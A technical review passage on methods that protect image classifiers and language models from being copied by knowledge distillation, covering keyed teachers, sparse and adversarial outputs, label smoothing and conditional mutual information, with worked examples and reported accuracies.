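Keeping the key secret does not stop the teacher's knowledge from spreading. An authorized student is an ordinary network with no lock of its own. If the partner company puts it into a product that returns probabilities, anyone who can query the product can distill from it. The unprotected student can even be more accurate than the teacher. On CIFAR-100, the keyed ResNet-18 student reached 79.86%, compared with 77.30% for the locked teacher and 78.24% for the normal teacher. A customer could also send a million images through the teacher, save the soft labels and pass on the file,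 which would be as useful for distillation as the key.

An owner who runs the server has a simpler way to treat customers differently. The owner knows which account sent each query, and can keep two networks, sending normal soft labels to licensed accounts and defended outputs (or just the top class) to the rest. Canceling a license is then quick, customers have no noise image to lose, and licensed users get the normal teacher's full accuracy. SDB saves the owner from running a second network, which seems a small advantage. A key in the input makes more sense for a classifier inside a sealed device that the owner can't reach, and Ye and colleagues name such devices as future work. But someone who opens the device can copy the weights instead of distilling the classifier.

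### Later designs move the authorization elsewhere

Later researchers kept the aim of helping some users and not others, but most of them stopped relying on a shared noise image.

*IDEA* (2024) addresses the problem of the shared key. Its protected classifier recognizes images that carry a particular user's key, and the method is also meant to trace a leaked model to its source. Training starts with one "expert" network that classifies images with the correct key and two that give random predictions, one for images with no key and one for images with a wrong key. All three are then distilled into a single network, so that nobody can extract the part that classifies correctly. Users therefore need the key to get correct predictions as well as to distill the model. A public service could not use this method, because customers without a key would get random answers.

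*Ungeneralizable Examples* (Ye and Wang, 2024), by two of SDB's designers, moves the lock from the model to the training data. The owner of a set of images publishes slightly altered versions that one chosen network can learn from normally but other networks learn from badly. The alterations preserve the direction in which each image would push the chosen network's weights during training, so that network can still learn. They also move the image's features, as measured by CLIP, a large general-purpose image model, away from the original's to mislead other networks.

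Ye and Wang address the problem that SDB leaves open. They assume that attackers can also get hold of the authorized network and distill it to learn what the altered images were meant to keep from them. To prevent this, they add an "undistill" loss based on the nasty teacher. Planning for the leak is sensible, but the protection now depends on a type of loss that attackers had already learned to get around.

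*DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the secret image with hardware. It addresses the case where a customer wants to distill a language model on its own machine to keep its data private, while the model's owner wants to keep the weights secret. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read.

The method relies on the fact that reordering two lists in the same way leaves the sum of their products unchanged. Prices of 2, 3 and 5 with quantities of 1, 4 and 2 make a bill of 24, in whatever order one lists the goods. If somebody shuffles the prices to 5, 2 and 3 and leaves the quantities alone, the bill comes to 19. The owner shuffles the model's weights with a secret reordering $\pi$ before delivery. The sealed area shuffles the input to match, and the two cancel in each layer:

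$$(x\pi)(\pi^{T}W) = xW$$

The rest of the work can run on an ordinary graphics processor, which has access only to shuffled weights. The sealed area is needed only once per pass, at the start. It does 0.44% of the arithmetic for a model with 3 billion parameters and 1.11% for one with 1.5 billion. Without it, the model returns random logits.

Mohanty and colleagues distilled models from the LLaMA and Qwen families into smaller ones. Authorized students improved on two question-answering tests, while unauthorized students' scores collapsed. They also considered a thief who trains the shuffled weights further on 1,000 labeled examples. Across four models and eight tasks, this thief's accuracy averaged 0.98 times the accuracy reached by training from random weights, compared with 1.69 times for a thief who had the true weights.

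The chance of guessing the reordering is one in $d!$, where $d$ is the width of the model, typically in the thousands, so blind guessing won't work. But shuffling moves the weights without changing their values, which a cleverer attacker might be able to exploit. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks, including ones that use hardware leaks, may weaken the protection, and they tested only standard distillation. Their design solves SDB's problem with keys, since the customer never handles the secret, but it leaves the authorized student unprotected in the customer's hands. Unlike SDB, it doesn't give unauthorized users even predictions.

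Some recent work on language models uses no key. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan et al., 2026) tunes a teacher to be either "distillable" or "undistillable". Students of the distillable version do better than students of an ordinary teacher, while the undistillable version stays good at its own tasks but makes its students collapse. An owner could serve the first version to partners and the second to the public, using customer accounts to tell them apart. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) edits the written reasoning that a language model returns so that it is less useful for training a copy. A provider could show the unedited text to accounts it trusts.

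Other methods use a secret only to detect copies afterwards. They cannot prevent distillation, but they give the owner some evidence to take to court. In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026), only the owner holds the key. It determines a faint mark in the teacher's logits, which a student picks up in training, and the owner later uses the key to check a suspected copy for that mark. The method does not cover services that return only the top class, or thieves who try to overwrite the mark. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) aims to trace a copy to the device whose outputs trained it, using physical differences between chips.

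## Sparse and entropy-shaped outputs

An owner who has no partners to help doesn't need a key, and may not need to retrain the network. The easiest way to give students less to learn from is to return fewer class probabilities.

Haoyu Ma, who had led the work on the nasty teacher, went on to study why its students do so badly even though it still ranks the right class first. In *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022) observed that a nasty teacher's outputs tend to be sparse, with most of the probability on a few classes, and argued that this sparsity was the key to the harm. If they were right, an owner could protect any trained network from distillation by making its outputs sparse directly. They called such a classifier a Stingy Teacher. *Nasty Adversarial Training* (2026) starts from the same observation but uses the sparsity to make classifiers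 harder to fool with altered images.

### Keeping only the top logits

For each input, the Stingy Teacher keeps the $N$ largest logits and sets the others to minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, softmax gives every removed class a probability of exactly zero at any temperature. With $N = 2$, the teacher keeps only the cat and dog logits for the cat photograph.

| Class | Logit | Stingy logit | Original probability at T = 4 | Stingy probability at T = 4 |
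|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Dog | 6 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Fox | 5 | −∞ | 0.16 | 0 |
| Truck | 1 | −∞ | 0.06 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | −∞ | 0.04 | 0 |

The top class stays the same, so the teacher loses no accuracy, but its log loss is infinite whenever the true class is outside the top $N$, because that class has probability zero. The power transform cannot recover the original probabilities of the classes set to zero.

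Truncation also lowers the entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

At $T = 4$, the entropy of the cat's output falls from 1.25 to 0.58. It now cannot exceed $\ln 2$ (0.69) at any temperature, while the original output's entropy could approach $\ln 5$ (1.61).

At $T = 1$, few customers would notice the change. The original teacher gave fox, truck and ship a combined probability of less than 0.7%, and real classifiers often give the non-target classes far less. In Ullah and Khojasteh's experiments, the median total non-target probability was 0.006 on CIFAR-100, 0.0004 on TinyImageNet and 0.0000008 on CIFAR-10. Such small probabilities matter only because a student's trainer can raise the temperature. If a single class held all of that 0.0000008, setting $T = 4$ would increase its probability to about 3%.

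### Why zeros might mislead a student

Ma and colleagues' argument starts from the distillation loss. Classes with a target of zero drop out of the KL divergence, which becomes a sum over the set $M$ of kept classes:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k \in M} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

A hard label marks one class as right and all the others as wrong. The Stingy Teacher paper argues that a student of its teacher cannot tell the classes within $M$ apart and will therefore make wrong predictions.

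The formula is correct, but the removed classes still affect the student. Its probabilities have to add up to one, so it can raise cat and dog only by lowering the rest. With the usual factor $T^2$, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's logit for class $j$ is

$$T\,(q_j - p_j)$$

where $q_j$ and $p_j$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at temperature $T$. For a removed class $p_j$ is zero, so training keeps lowering that logit as long as the student gives the class any probability at all.

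The target still gives 0.73 to cat and 0.27 to dog, so the claim that the student cannot tell the kept classes apart is too strong. A student that reproduced this target exactly would put the cat's logit 4 above the dog's, and at $T = 1$ it would give "cat" a probability of 0.98.

However, this target is hard to reproduce. At $T = 4$, the student must place a removed class's logit about 26 below the cat's to give that class a probability of 0.001. At $T = 20$, the distance grows to about 126, while the gap between cat and dog is still 4. A student whose logits span more than a hundred units could easily get a difference of 4 wrong. It may therefore confuse the kept classes, especially if it is small.

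The argument also assumes that the student has no other training signal, but its trainer can use the teacher's top class instead, or true labels if any are available.

### The role of temperature

Much of the harm seems to depend on the temperature. If a student already matches the original teacher's probabilities for the cat exactly, an ordinary teacher gives it zero loss, but the stingy target gives it a loss of $-\ln S$, where $S$ is the total probability the original teacher gave the kept classes at that temperature. The table compares this loss with the loss from a target that reverses the resemblances, with logits 10, 0, 1, 5 and 6. The figures in parentheses include the factor $T^2$.

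| Temperature | Loss from the stingy target | Loss from the reversed target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 (0.007) | 0.13 (0.13) |
| 4 | 0.30 (4.8) | 0.33 (5.3) |
| 20 | 0.75 (299) | 0.02 (9.6) |

At $T = 1$, the zeros barely affect this student. At $T = 4$, they affect it about as much as the reversed resemblances do, and at $T = 20$, about 30 times as much.

The factor $T^2$ is part of the reason. It is meant to offset the shrinking gradients of ordinary soft labels. At a high temperature, an ordinary teacher's probabilities and the student's both approach $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes, so the difference between them almost disappears. A stingy target approaches $1/N$ for each of the $N$ kept classes and stays at zero for the others. The difference therefore remains large, and multiplying by $T^2$ makes the gradients grow as the temperature rises.

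Ma and colleagues saw a related pattern in 2021 with the nasty teacher, which did more harm at higher temperatures and less when the teacher's outputs had little weight in the student's training. A sensible trainer who saw a row of exact zeros would try a lower temperature.

### The first experiments

Ma and colleagues tested the Stingy Teacher on several datasets, using both standard distillation and data-free distillation, in which a second network generates the training images. They reported that it harmed students more than the nasty teacher did in both settings. On CIFAR-100, they also compared three kinds of altered logits, called stingy-sparse, stingy-smooth and reversed. This comparison can help separate the effect of missing classes from that of wrong resemblances.

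*Adversarial Sparse Teacher* (Yilmaz and Keles, 2024) repeated the standard test with a ResNet-18 teacher, distilling at $T = 4$ on CIFAR-10 and $T = 20$ on CIFAR-100. All figures are student accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Student | From scratch | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Stingy Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN | 86.64 | 87.76 | 82.98 | 83.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNetC-20 | 92.37 | 92.27 | 88.54 | 67.98 |
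| CIFAR-10 | ResNetC-32 | 93.41 | 92.94 | 90.07 | 74.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.03 | 95.39 | 93.76 | 92.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 | 72.10 | 74.38 | 65.01 | 50.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 78.28 | 79.12 | 74.68 | 55.30 |

On CIFAR-100, both students of the Stingy Teacher scored more than 20 points lower than they did when trained from scratch, which is consistent with the arithmetic for $T = 20$.

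The CIFAR-10 results are harder to explain. Yilmaz and Keles give the share of classes kept as 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the Stingy Teacher would keep only one and return a hard label. On the teacher's own training images, these labels would be nearly the same as the true ones, so a ResNetC-20 student trained on them should come close to 92% accuracy rather than the reported 68%.

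The paper may have swapped the two shares. The choice of optimizer may also have contributed. The CNN, which lost only 3.5 points, was trained with Adam, which largely cancels out the overall size of the gradients, while the residual networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent, which does not. But ResNet-18, one of the residual networks, lost only 2.6 points, so the optimizer cannot be the whole explanation.

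The large drops in student accuracy depend on the setup. In 2025, Ye and colleagues applied ordinary distillation to Stingy Teachers on CIFAR-100, and all four students finished within 0.2 points of the label-smoothing student.

### Whether a biased target makes a bad student

Engineers who want distillation to work also truncate outputs, because storing them in full takes a lot of space. At every position in a training text, a language model gives a probability to each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 entries. Keeping only the top $K$ probabilities saves space, but *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution, and reports that students perform worse as a result.

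A bias is an error that does not average out over many examples. The loss on a truncated target is lowest when the student gives each kept class the probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{S}$$

and gives the others nothing. For the cat at $T = 1$, $S$ is 0.993, so the student learns to overrate cat and dog by 0.7%. At $T = 4$, $S$ is 0.74 and the student overrates them by 35%. More photographs of the same kind would not correct this.

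Anshumann and colleagues avoid the bias by sampling. They draw classes at random, favoring the likelier ones, and weight the draws so that their average matches the teacher's full distribution. In the simplest version, a single draw for the cat at $T = 4$ would return "fox" 16% of the time. Each target is still sparse, but over many draws "fox" appears in the student's targets about as often as the teacher's probability implies. An owner who wants to prevent copying would have to avoid such random draws, because a customer could repeat a query and reconstruct the missing probabilities from the answers.

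Their proof does not imply that a truncated target ruins a student. The students they report were weaker but still usable, and even simple corrections for the missing probability helped. Truncation can remove more probability from a language model's output than from a confident image classifier's. Many sentences have dozens of reasonable next words, so at $T = 1$ the classes outside the top few can hold a sizable share of the language model's probability, while the image classifier assigns them almost none. Truncation also divides every kept probability by the same $S$, so the right class stays on top and the ratio of the cat probability to the dog probability does not change.

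Some researchers think the top of the distribution is the most useful part. *TopKD* (2025), a distillation method for cooperative image classifiers, gives special weight to the top logits and outperformed other methods on several datasets, though its students could still see the other logits. *Distillation Traps and Guards* lists noise in the tail as one reason distillation of language models fails, so removing a tail that is mostly noise could help the student.

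Someone training a knockoff student can also correct the bias without the owner's help. The zeros are obviously artificial, so the trainer can replace them with a guess. Suppose the trainer gives each missing class a logit 4 below the dog's. At $T = 4$, the probabilities become 0.56 for cat, 0.21 for dog and 0.08 for each of the other three classes. The original probabilities were 0.54, 0.20, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.04, and the KL divergence from these to the guess is only 0.04.

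The guess doesn't recover the order of fox, truck and ship, but the outputs for other photographs reveal some of it. The fox will come second in some pictures of cats, so the truncated outputs, averaged over thousands of pictures, would show that cats look more like foxes than like trucks. Truncation therefore removes some detail about each image but hides much less about how the classes are related.

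### The Adversarial Sparse Teacher

The Stingy Teacher edits the outputs after an ordinary network has computed them, so anyone who obtains the network can skip the editing. Yilmaz and Keles wanted the protection to be part of the weights, so they trained a network to produce misleading outputs. Their design, the Adversarial Sparse Teacher, combines sparse targets with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail.

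To make an adversarial example, Yilmaz and Keles start from a training image and change its pixels slightly in the direction that most increases a normal network's classification loss. They repeat this step 40 times and limit the total change to each pixel. The result may still look like a cat to a person while the network gives its highest score to "frog". They chose these images because an example that fools one network often fools others, and they hoped the mistakes would also carry over to students.

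The teacher $f$ then learns to treat the unaltered image $x$ partly as if it were the altered one, $x'$:

$$L = \alpha\tau^2 D_{EPD}\big[f_\tau(x),\ \text{sparse}_\tau(f(x'))\big] + (1-\alpha)\,H(y, f(x))$$

The "sparse" operation keeps only the top few logits, as in the Stingy Teacher. The cross-entropy term keeps the true class on top, and the weight $\alpha$ is small, between 0.03 and 0.05 in the main experiments. This loss moves the teacher toward a specific wrong output, whereas the nasty teacher's loss rewards distance from a normal output in any direction.

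#### What the new loss does to the outputs

In place of the KL divergence, Yilmaz and Keles use a measure of their own, the exponential predictive divergence (EPD). With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the target, it is

$$D_{EPD}(p,q) = \sum_i e^{p_i}(p_i - q_i)$$

They introduced it because the KL divergence did not let them shape the outputs as they wished. EPD is not a divergence in the usual sense, because it can be negative and is not smallest when the two distributions agree. When the probabilities are small, $e^{p_i}$ is close to $1 + p_i$. Since $p$ and $q$ both add up to one, the sum reduces to $\sum_i (p_i^2 - p_i q_i)$, which is smallest at

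$$p_i = \frac{q_i}{2} + \frac{1}{2K}$$

This is the midpoint between the sparse target and the uniform distribution. On its own, the EPD term therefore moves the teacher only about halfway to the wrong answer and spreads the rest of the probability evenly.

The measured outputs fit this calculation. In the first version of the design, the target for a ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-100 kept 7 of the 100 classes. If those seven shared the target equally, each would get 7.6% at the midpoint and every other class would get 0.5%. Yilmaz and Keles describe almost uniform outputs with about six to eight peaks. The midpoint's entropy would be 1.67 in base-10 logarithms, where the maximum for 100 classes is 2. They measured average entropies of 1.77 and 1.56 for two classes of images, compared with 2.00 for a normal teacher and 0.25 and 0.71 for a nasty one.

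The targets are therefore sparse, but the outputs have high entropy, which Yilmaz and Keles consider an advantage because it helps confuse attackers. Moving only halfway also protects the teacher's accuracy. In a later version of the experiment, a teacher trained with EPD reached 77.02% on CIFAR-100, compared with 67.25% for one trained with the KL divergence. Their students scored 44.01% and 62.34%, respectively.

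#### Results and sensitivity to the settings

Yilmaz and Keles trained a control to separate the effect of adversarial images from that of sparsity. The control used the same loss, but its sparse targets came from a normal teacher's outputs on unaltered images. The table gives accuracies in percent for the first version on CIFAR-100.

| Teacher | Network measured | Normal teacher | Control | Adversarial Sparse Teacher |
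|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Teacher | 78.28 | 77.92 | 76.61 |
| ResNet-18 | ShuffleNetV2 student | 74.38 | 68.47 | 43.25 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 student | 79.12 | 77.42 | 65.90 |
| ResNet-50 | Teacher | 77.55 | 77.25 | 77.85 |
| ResNet-50 | ShuffleNetV2 student | 74.00 | 70.28 | 43.18 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 student | 79.27 | 76.16 | 65.05 |

The adversarial targets did far more harm than the sparse targets from unaltered images. The ShuffleNetV2 students fell about 29 points below the 72.10% they could reach when trained from scratch. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10. The CNN student fell from 86.64% to 79.82%, and the ResNet-18 student from 95.03% to 93.66%.

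Yilmaz and Keles later varied the number of classes in the target, again on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 as both teacher and student. The table shows the results for two values of the weight $\alpha$, with $\tau = 20$.

| Classes kept | Teacher, α = 0.03 | Student, α = 0.03 | Teacher, α = 0.035 | Student, α = 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.07 | 75.56 | 76.71 | 70.99 |
| 2 | 77.02 | 44.01 | 76.53 | 52.46 |
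| 3 | 76.65 | 72.50 | 76.38 | 54.96 |
| 5 | 77.40 | 77.08 | 76.64 | 62.32 |
| 7 | 77.29 | 77.86 | 76.94 | 69.53 |
| 10 | 77.12 | 78.26 | 76.75 | 78.25 |
| 100 | 77.61 | 79.05 | 78.24 | 79.36 |

Without sparsity, in the bottom row, adversarial targets did no harm. The design needs both sparsity and adversarial targets, and it also needs very particular settings. At $\alpha = 0.03$, keeping two classes brought the student down to 44.01%, but keeping one gave 75.56% and keeping three gave 72.50%. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.035 lowered the three-class result by more than 17 points.

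There is no obvious reason why three classes should protect much less than two at one weight and almost as well at another, though chance variation between runs may explain part of the difference. Across this experiment and related ones, Yilmaz and Keles tried 34 combinations of settings and preferred the one that harmed the student most relative to the teacher's loss of accuracy. That combination also gave the lowest student accuracy of all, 44.01%. If chance contributed to that result, the chosen setting would probably harm the student less in a repeat.

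An owner can search for a damaging combination in the same way, but can test it only on students the owner trains. The damage was greatest with $\tau$ between 20 and 30, close to the temperature of 20 used to train the CIFAR-100 students. Someone training a knockoff student could use another temperature, or ignore the false peaks and train on the top class alone.

Yilmaz and Keles also compared each teacher's outputs within a class, measuring the KL divergence between its output for one randomly chosen image and its outputs for other images in that class. For two classes, the averages were 0.0008 and 0.0016 with a normal teacher, 0.49 and 1.07 with a nasty one, and 0.03 and 0.68 with the Adversarial Sparse Teacher. They consider the normal teacher's consistency undesirable for protection. Ye and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that a student learns least from outputs that hardly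 vary within a class. These measurements cannot settle the disagreement, because the normal teacher's outputs had almost the maximum entropy, so they were all close to uniform and could not differ much.

### Scores that no longer follow resemblance

A nasty teacher might lower its loss by adding a tall second peak at "dog" for every picture of a cat. The output would be far from normal but would still show that cats look like dogs. Zi Wang, Chengcheng Li and Husheng Li tried to prevent this in 2022 with the semantic nasty teacher. As Ye and colleagues describe it, training separates the output scores from the similarities between classes, so a high second score no longer identifies a similar class.

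This kind of change can leave entropy the same. If the cat's four lower logits are reordered so that truck and ship outrank dog and fox, the entropy at $T = 4$ is still 1.25. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which class has which, so it does not measure whether the resemblances are right.

Consistently rearranging the scores does not destroy information either. If the score for "truck" rises whenever a cat looks like a dog, the student still receives a signal about which cats look like dogs, but in the "truck" score. A student that needs only the top class may be able to use that signal. To remove it, the teacher would have to give different cats the same scores, or scores unrelated to their appearance.

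In Ye and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a semantic nasty ResNet-50 was 77.77% accurate, compared with 77.31% for a nasty one and 77.81% for a normal one. A semantic nasty VGG16 reached 72.59%, while the nasty and normal versions both reached 73.75%. The semantic nasty teachers did not protect better than the nasty ones under ordinary distillation, and in three of four pairings their students scored slightly higher than the nasty teachers' students.

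### Label smoothing as an accidental defense

Some owners may have unintentionally made their classifiers harder to distill by training them with label smoothing. In an early example from Müller and colleagues, label smoothing made an MNIST teacher more accurate but its student worse.

A teacher that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and five classes, would return 0.92 for "cat" and 0.02 for every other class on every picture of a cat. The cat logit would be 3.83 above each of the others. No temperature can reveal resemblances between classes that are absent from the logits. At $T = 4$, the probabilities become 0.39 for cat and 0.15 for each other class, so dog and ship are still equal.

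Smoothing raises entropy, whereas the Stingy Teacher lowers it. For the cat at $T = 1$, the original output has an entropy of 0.13 and the perfectly smoothed one 0.39. At $T = 4$, the figures are 1.25 and 1.51. Ye and colleagues also found higher entropy with smoothing in real networks. On CIFAR-100 test images, a ResNet-50 had an average entropy of 0.064 when trained normally and 0.152 when trained with label smoothing. Higher entropy does not mean that a student can learn more, because the perfectly smoothed output spreads its probability more widely than the original but carries no information beyond the class name.

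Label smoothing would be an unusually easy defense to adopt because it changes only the training targets. In the same experiments, it also raised the ResNet-50 teacher's accuracy from 77.81% to 78.45% and the VGG16 teacher's from 73.75% to 73.90%.

But real networks do not fit the smoothed targets perfectly. One picture of a cat might get 0.022 for dog and 0.018 for ship, and another the reverse. A student's trainer can magnify these small differences after subtracting the average output for cats. Ye and colleagues still managed to distill label-smoothed teachers. On CIFAR-100, the best student in each of four pairings beat the label-smoothing student by 0.05 to 0.87 points.

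## Conditional mutual information as a measure of what a teacher gives away

An owner who wants to remove the small differences that label smoothing leaves between outputs of the same class needs a way to measure them, such as conditional mutual information (CMI). *Conditional Mutual Information Constrained Deep Learning for Classification* (Yang, Hamidi and colleagues, 2023) introduced CMI as a way to describe a classifier's outputs, to help train more accurate classifiers. Ye and colleagues later based their defense against distillation on it.

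### From the definition to a working formula

Let $X$ be an image, $Y$ its true label, and $\hat Y$ a label drawn at random from the probabilities the teacher returns for $X$. For the cat photograph, about 18 draws in 1,000 would give "dog". CMI, written $I(X;\hat Y\,|\,Y)$, is the amount such a draw reveals about the image to someone who already knows the true label. For a single class $y$, the definition from information theory is

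$$I(X;\hat Y\,|\,Y=y) = \sum_x \sum_i P(x,i\,|\,y)\,\ln\frac{P(x,i\,|\,y)}{P(x\,|\,y)\,P(i\,|\,y)}$$

where $i$ runs over the labels that the draw can give. The teacher sees only the image, so once the image is fixed, the true label has no further effect on the draw. This means that $P(x,i\,|\,y) = P(x\,|\,y)\,p_i(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the teacher's output for $x$. After substitution, $P(x\,|\,y)$ cancels inside the logarithm. The remaining denominator, $P(i\,|\,y)$, is the probability of label $i$ averaged over all images of the class. With $s^y$ for this mean output, the formula becomes

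$$I(X;\hat Y\,|\,Y=y) = \sum_x P(x\,|\,y)\; D\big(p(x)\,\|\,s^y\big)$$

CMI is the average of this quantity over all classes. To estimate it, one runs labeled images through the teacher, computes the mean output for each class, and averages the KL divergence from each output to the mean of its class. If the logarithms are natural, the result is in units called nats.

Yang and colleagues picture each output as a point in a space with one coordinate per class. The outputs for images of cats form a cluster centered on their mean, and CMI measures how far points spread around the centers of their clusters. CMI is zero only if all the outputs within each class are identical.

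In distillation, CMI also measures how much a student that has learned the mean output for each class could still learn from the teacher's soft labels. If a student identifies the class of every image correctly but always returns the teacher's mean output for that class, its average KL divergence from the teacher at $T = 1$ is exactly the CMI.

Reducing CMI need not make a classifier less useful. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Shield Defense*, proved that

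$$I(X;\hat Y\,|\,Y) = I(X;\hat Y) - I(\hat Y;Y)$$

The first term on the right is all the information the draw gives about the image, and the second is the information it gives about the true label, which is what customers pay for. When Yang and colleagues compared well-known ImageNet classifiers, larger networks had lower CMI than smaller ones of the same family. CMI divided by a measure of the distance between classes had a correlation of 0.99 with the error rate.

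### Two photographs of cats

Suppose a three-class teacher returns (0.99, 0.008, 0.002) for one photograph of a cat and (0.99, 0.002, 0.008) for another. The classes are cat, dog and fox, so the first cat looks more like a dog and the second more like a fox. If these are the only two cats, the mean output is (0.99, 0.005, 0.005). Each output has the same divergence from it:

$$0.008\ln\frac{0.008}{0.005} + 0.002\ln\frac{0.002}{0.005} \approx 0.0019$$

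A student's trainer can change this number with the power transform.

| Power | Temperature | First output | Dog and fox together | Ratio of dog to fox | CMI in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.99, 0.008, 0.002) | 1% | 4.0 | 0.0019 |
| 0.5 | 2 | (0.881, 0.079, 0.040) | 12% | 2.0 | 0.0067 |
| 0.25 | 4 | (0.661, 0.198, 0.140) | 34% | 1.4 | 0.0050 |

As the temperature rises, dog and fox receive more of the probability, so a difference between them counts for more, but the difference itself shrinks. CMI peaks at about 0.0069, near power 0.43. At power zero, every output would be uniform and CMI would be zero. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, where the CMI curves for beavers, orchids and motorcycles each peaked at a power between 0.25 and 0.75.

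A low CMI at $T = 1$ can therefore be misleading. Suppose a second teacher returns (0.9999, 0.00009, 0.00001) for the first cat and swaps the last two numbers for the second. Its CMI at $T = 1$ is about 0.00004, roughly a fiftieth of the first teacher's. At $T = 4$ its CMI is 0.0048, almost the same as the first teacher's 0.0050. The second teacher is more confident, but someone who raises the temperature can learn nearly as much from it.

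A CMI that is small at one temperature may be larger at another, so the defender has to keep it low at all of them. The exception would be a network whose outputs within a class were all identical, since they would stay identical at every temperature, but no real network achieves this. Ye and colleagues also allow for a student's trainer who picks a different power for each class, so their training method penalizes each class's peak CMI separately.

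The decline in CMI beyond the peak protects the teacher less than it appears to, because the standard distillation loss multiplies the divergence by $T^2$. For the two cats, CMI times $T^2$ is 0.0019 at $T = 1$, 0.027 at $T = 2$ and 0.080 at $T = 4$, and it approaches 0.16 as $T$ goes to infinity. The limit depends on how much the logits vary within the class, which raising the temperature does not change.

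### Concentration and confidence

A teacher's outputs for a class can be tightly grouped without being confident. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a single output, while CMI measures how much the outputs within a class differ from one another. For each class, CMI is the entropy of the mean output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs. For the two cats at $T = 1$, that is 0.0629 minus 0.0610, or 0.0019 again.

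| Outputs for the two cats | Average entropy | CMI |
|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) for both | 0.063 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.008, 0.002) and (0.99, 0.002, 0.008) | 0.061 | 0.0019 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for both | 0.95 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.90 | 0.052 |

Ye and colleagues found the same separation in trained networks. The average entropy of a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR-100 test images was 0.102 with their CMI-minimizing method (CMIM), compared with 0.064 for ordinary training and 0.152 for label smoothing. The CMIM teacher was therefore less confident than the ordinary one, but its peak CMI was lower than that of any other defended teacher they plotted, including the label-smoothed one.

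### The argument from concentration

Ye and colleagues argue for lowering CMI on the grounds that students benefit from variation in the teacher's outputs within a class. If the teacher gives the same output for every input in a class, a student whose trainer already has the true labels receives one fixed target per class, as in label smoothing. If these targets are about as good as label-smoothing targets, the knockoff student should do no better than a student trained with label smoothing.

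This reasoning does not depend on the distillation method. If the teacher's outputs are identical for two cats, no procedure that uses only those outputs and the label can tell the cats apart, even if the trainer sharpens, flattens or otherwise reworks the outputs.

Müller and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019 when they distilled a ResNet-56 into the smaller AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Students of an ordinary teacher beat a student trained directly with label smoothing at every temperature tested. Students of label-smoothed teachers, whose outputs form tighter clusters, did no better than that student and sometimes worse, even though some of these teachers were more accurate than the ordinary one.

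The argument does not cover attackers who lack true labels, because CMI is calculated as if the label were already known. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a teacher that outputs only the correct label. Its CMI is zero, and distillation becomes ordinary training on labels, but the teacher still gives these attackers the labels they lack.

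Fang and colleagues also define CMI differently. They apply it to language models, which choose the next word fragment from a large vocabulary, and they replace the random draw $\hat Y$ with the whole vector of logits. For the two cats, the logits identify the photograph with certainty, so the CMI is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however small the difference between the outputs. The version based on a random draw gives 0.0019 nats because it weights each difference by the probability involved. The random-draw version is therefore more useful to an owner who wants to know how much a student is likely to learn.

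### Teachers trained to vary more

If variation within a class helps students, a teacher with more of it should teach better. Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information*, tested this before members of the same group turned the idea into a defense. They took a trained network, computed the mean output of each class and held those means fixed. They then trained the network for another 20 passes through the CIFAR-100 images to maximize

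$$\text{average of } \ln p_y(x) \;+\; \lambda\,\text{CMI}$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the true class $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on CMI.

The experiments covered 12 teacher-student pairs and 11 distillation methods, with each result averaged over five runs. The high-CMI teacher produced a better student in all 132 combinations. The largest gain, 3.32 percentage points (from 71.73% to 75.05%), came with attention transfer, a method that copies a network's internal feature maps, which customers of a prediction service cannot see. With standard distillation, which needs only the probabilities, the gains ranged from 0.18 to 2.88 points. The high-CMI teachers themselves lost 0.25 to 0.89 points of accuracy, so the students' gains did not come from more accurate teachers.

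Students with little training data gained the most from a high-CMI teacher. When a ResNet-20 student learned from a ResNet-56 teacher, using the high-CMI version of the teacher raised the student's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points with all the training images, but from 52.30% to 58.02% with 5% of them. In another test, the researchers removed ten of the 100 classes from a student's training images. The student of an ordinary teacher recognized 2.70% of test images from the missing classes, while the student of a high-CMI teacher recognized 32.78%. The second student had learned about those classes from the soft labels on images of other classes, as Hinton and colleagues' student had learned to recognize 3s.

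The 2024 paper also proposes that temperature helps distillation because it raises the teacher's CMI. In the teacher-student pair it discusses in most detail, both the teacher's CMI and the student's accuracy peaked at $T = 2$. But temperature alone did not match the extra training. In tests of 24 combinations of teacher and student temperatures for three pairs, the high-CMI teacher produced the better student every time.

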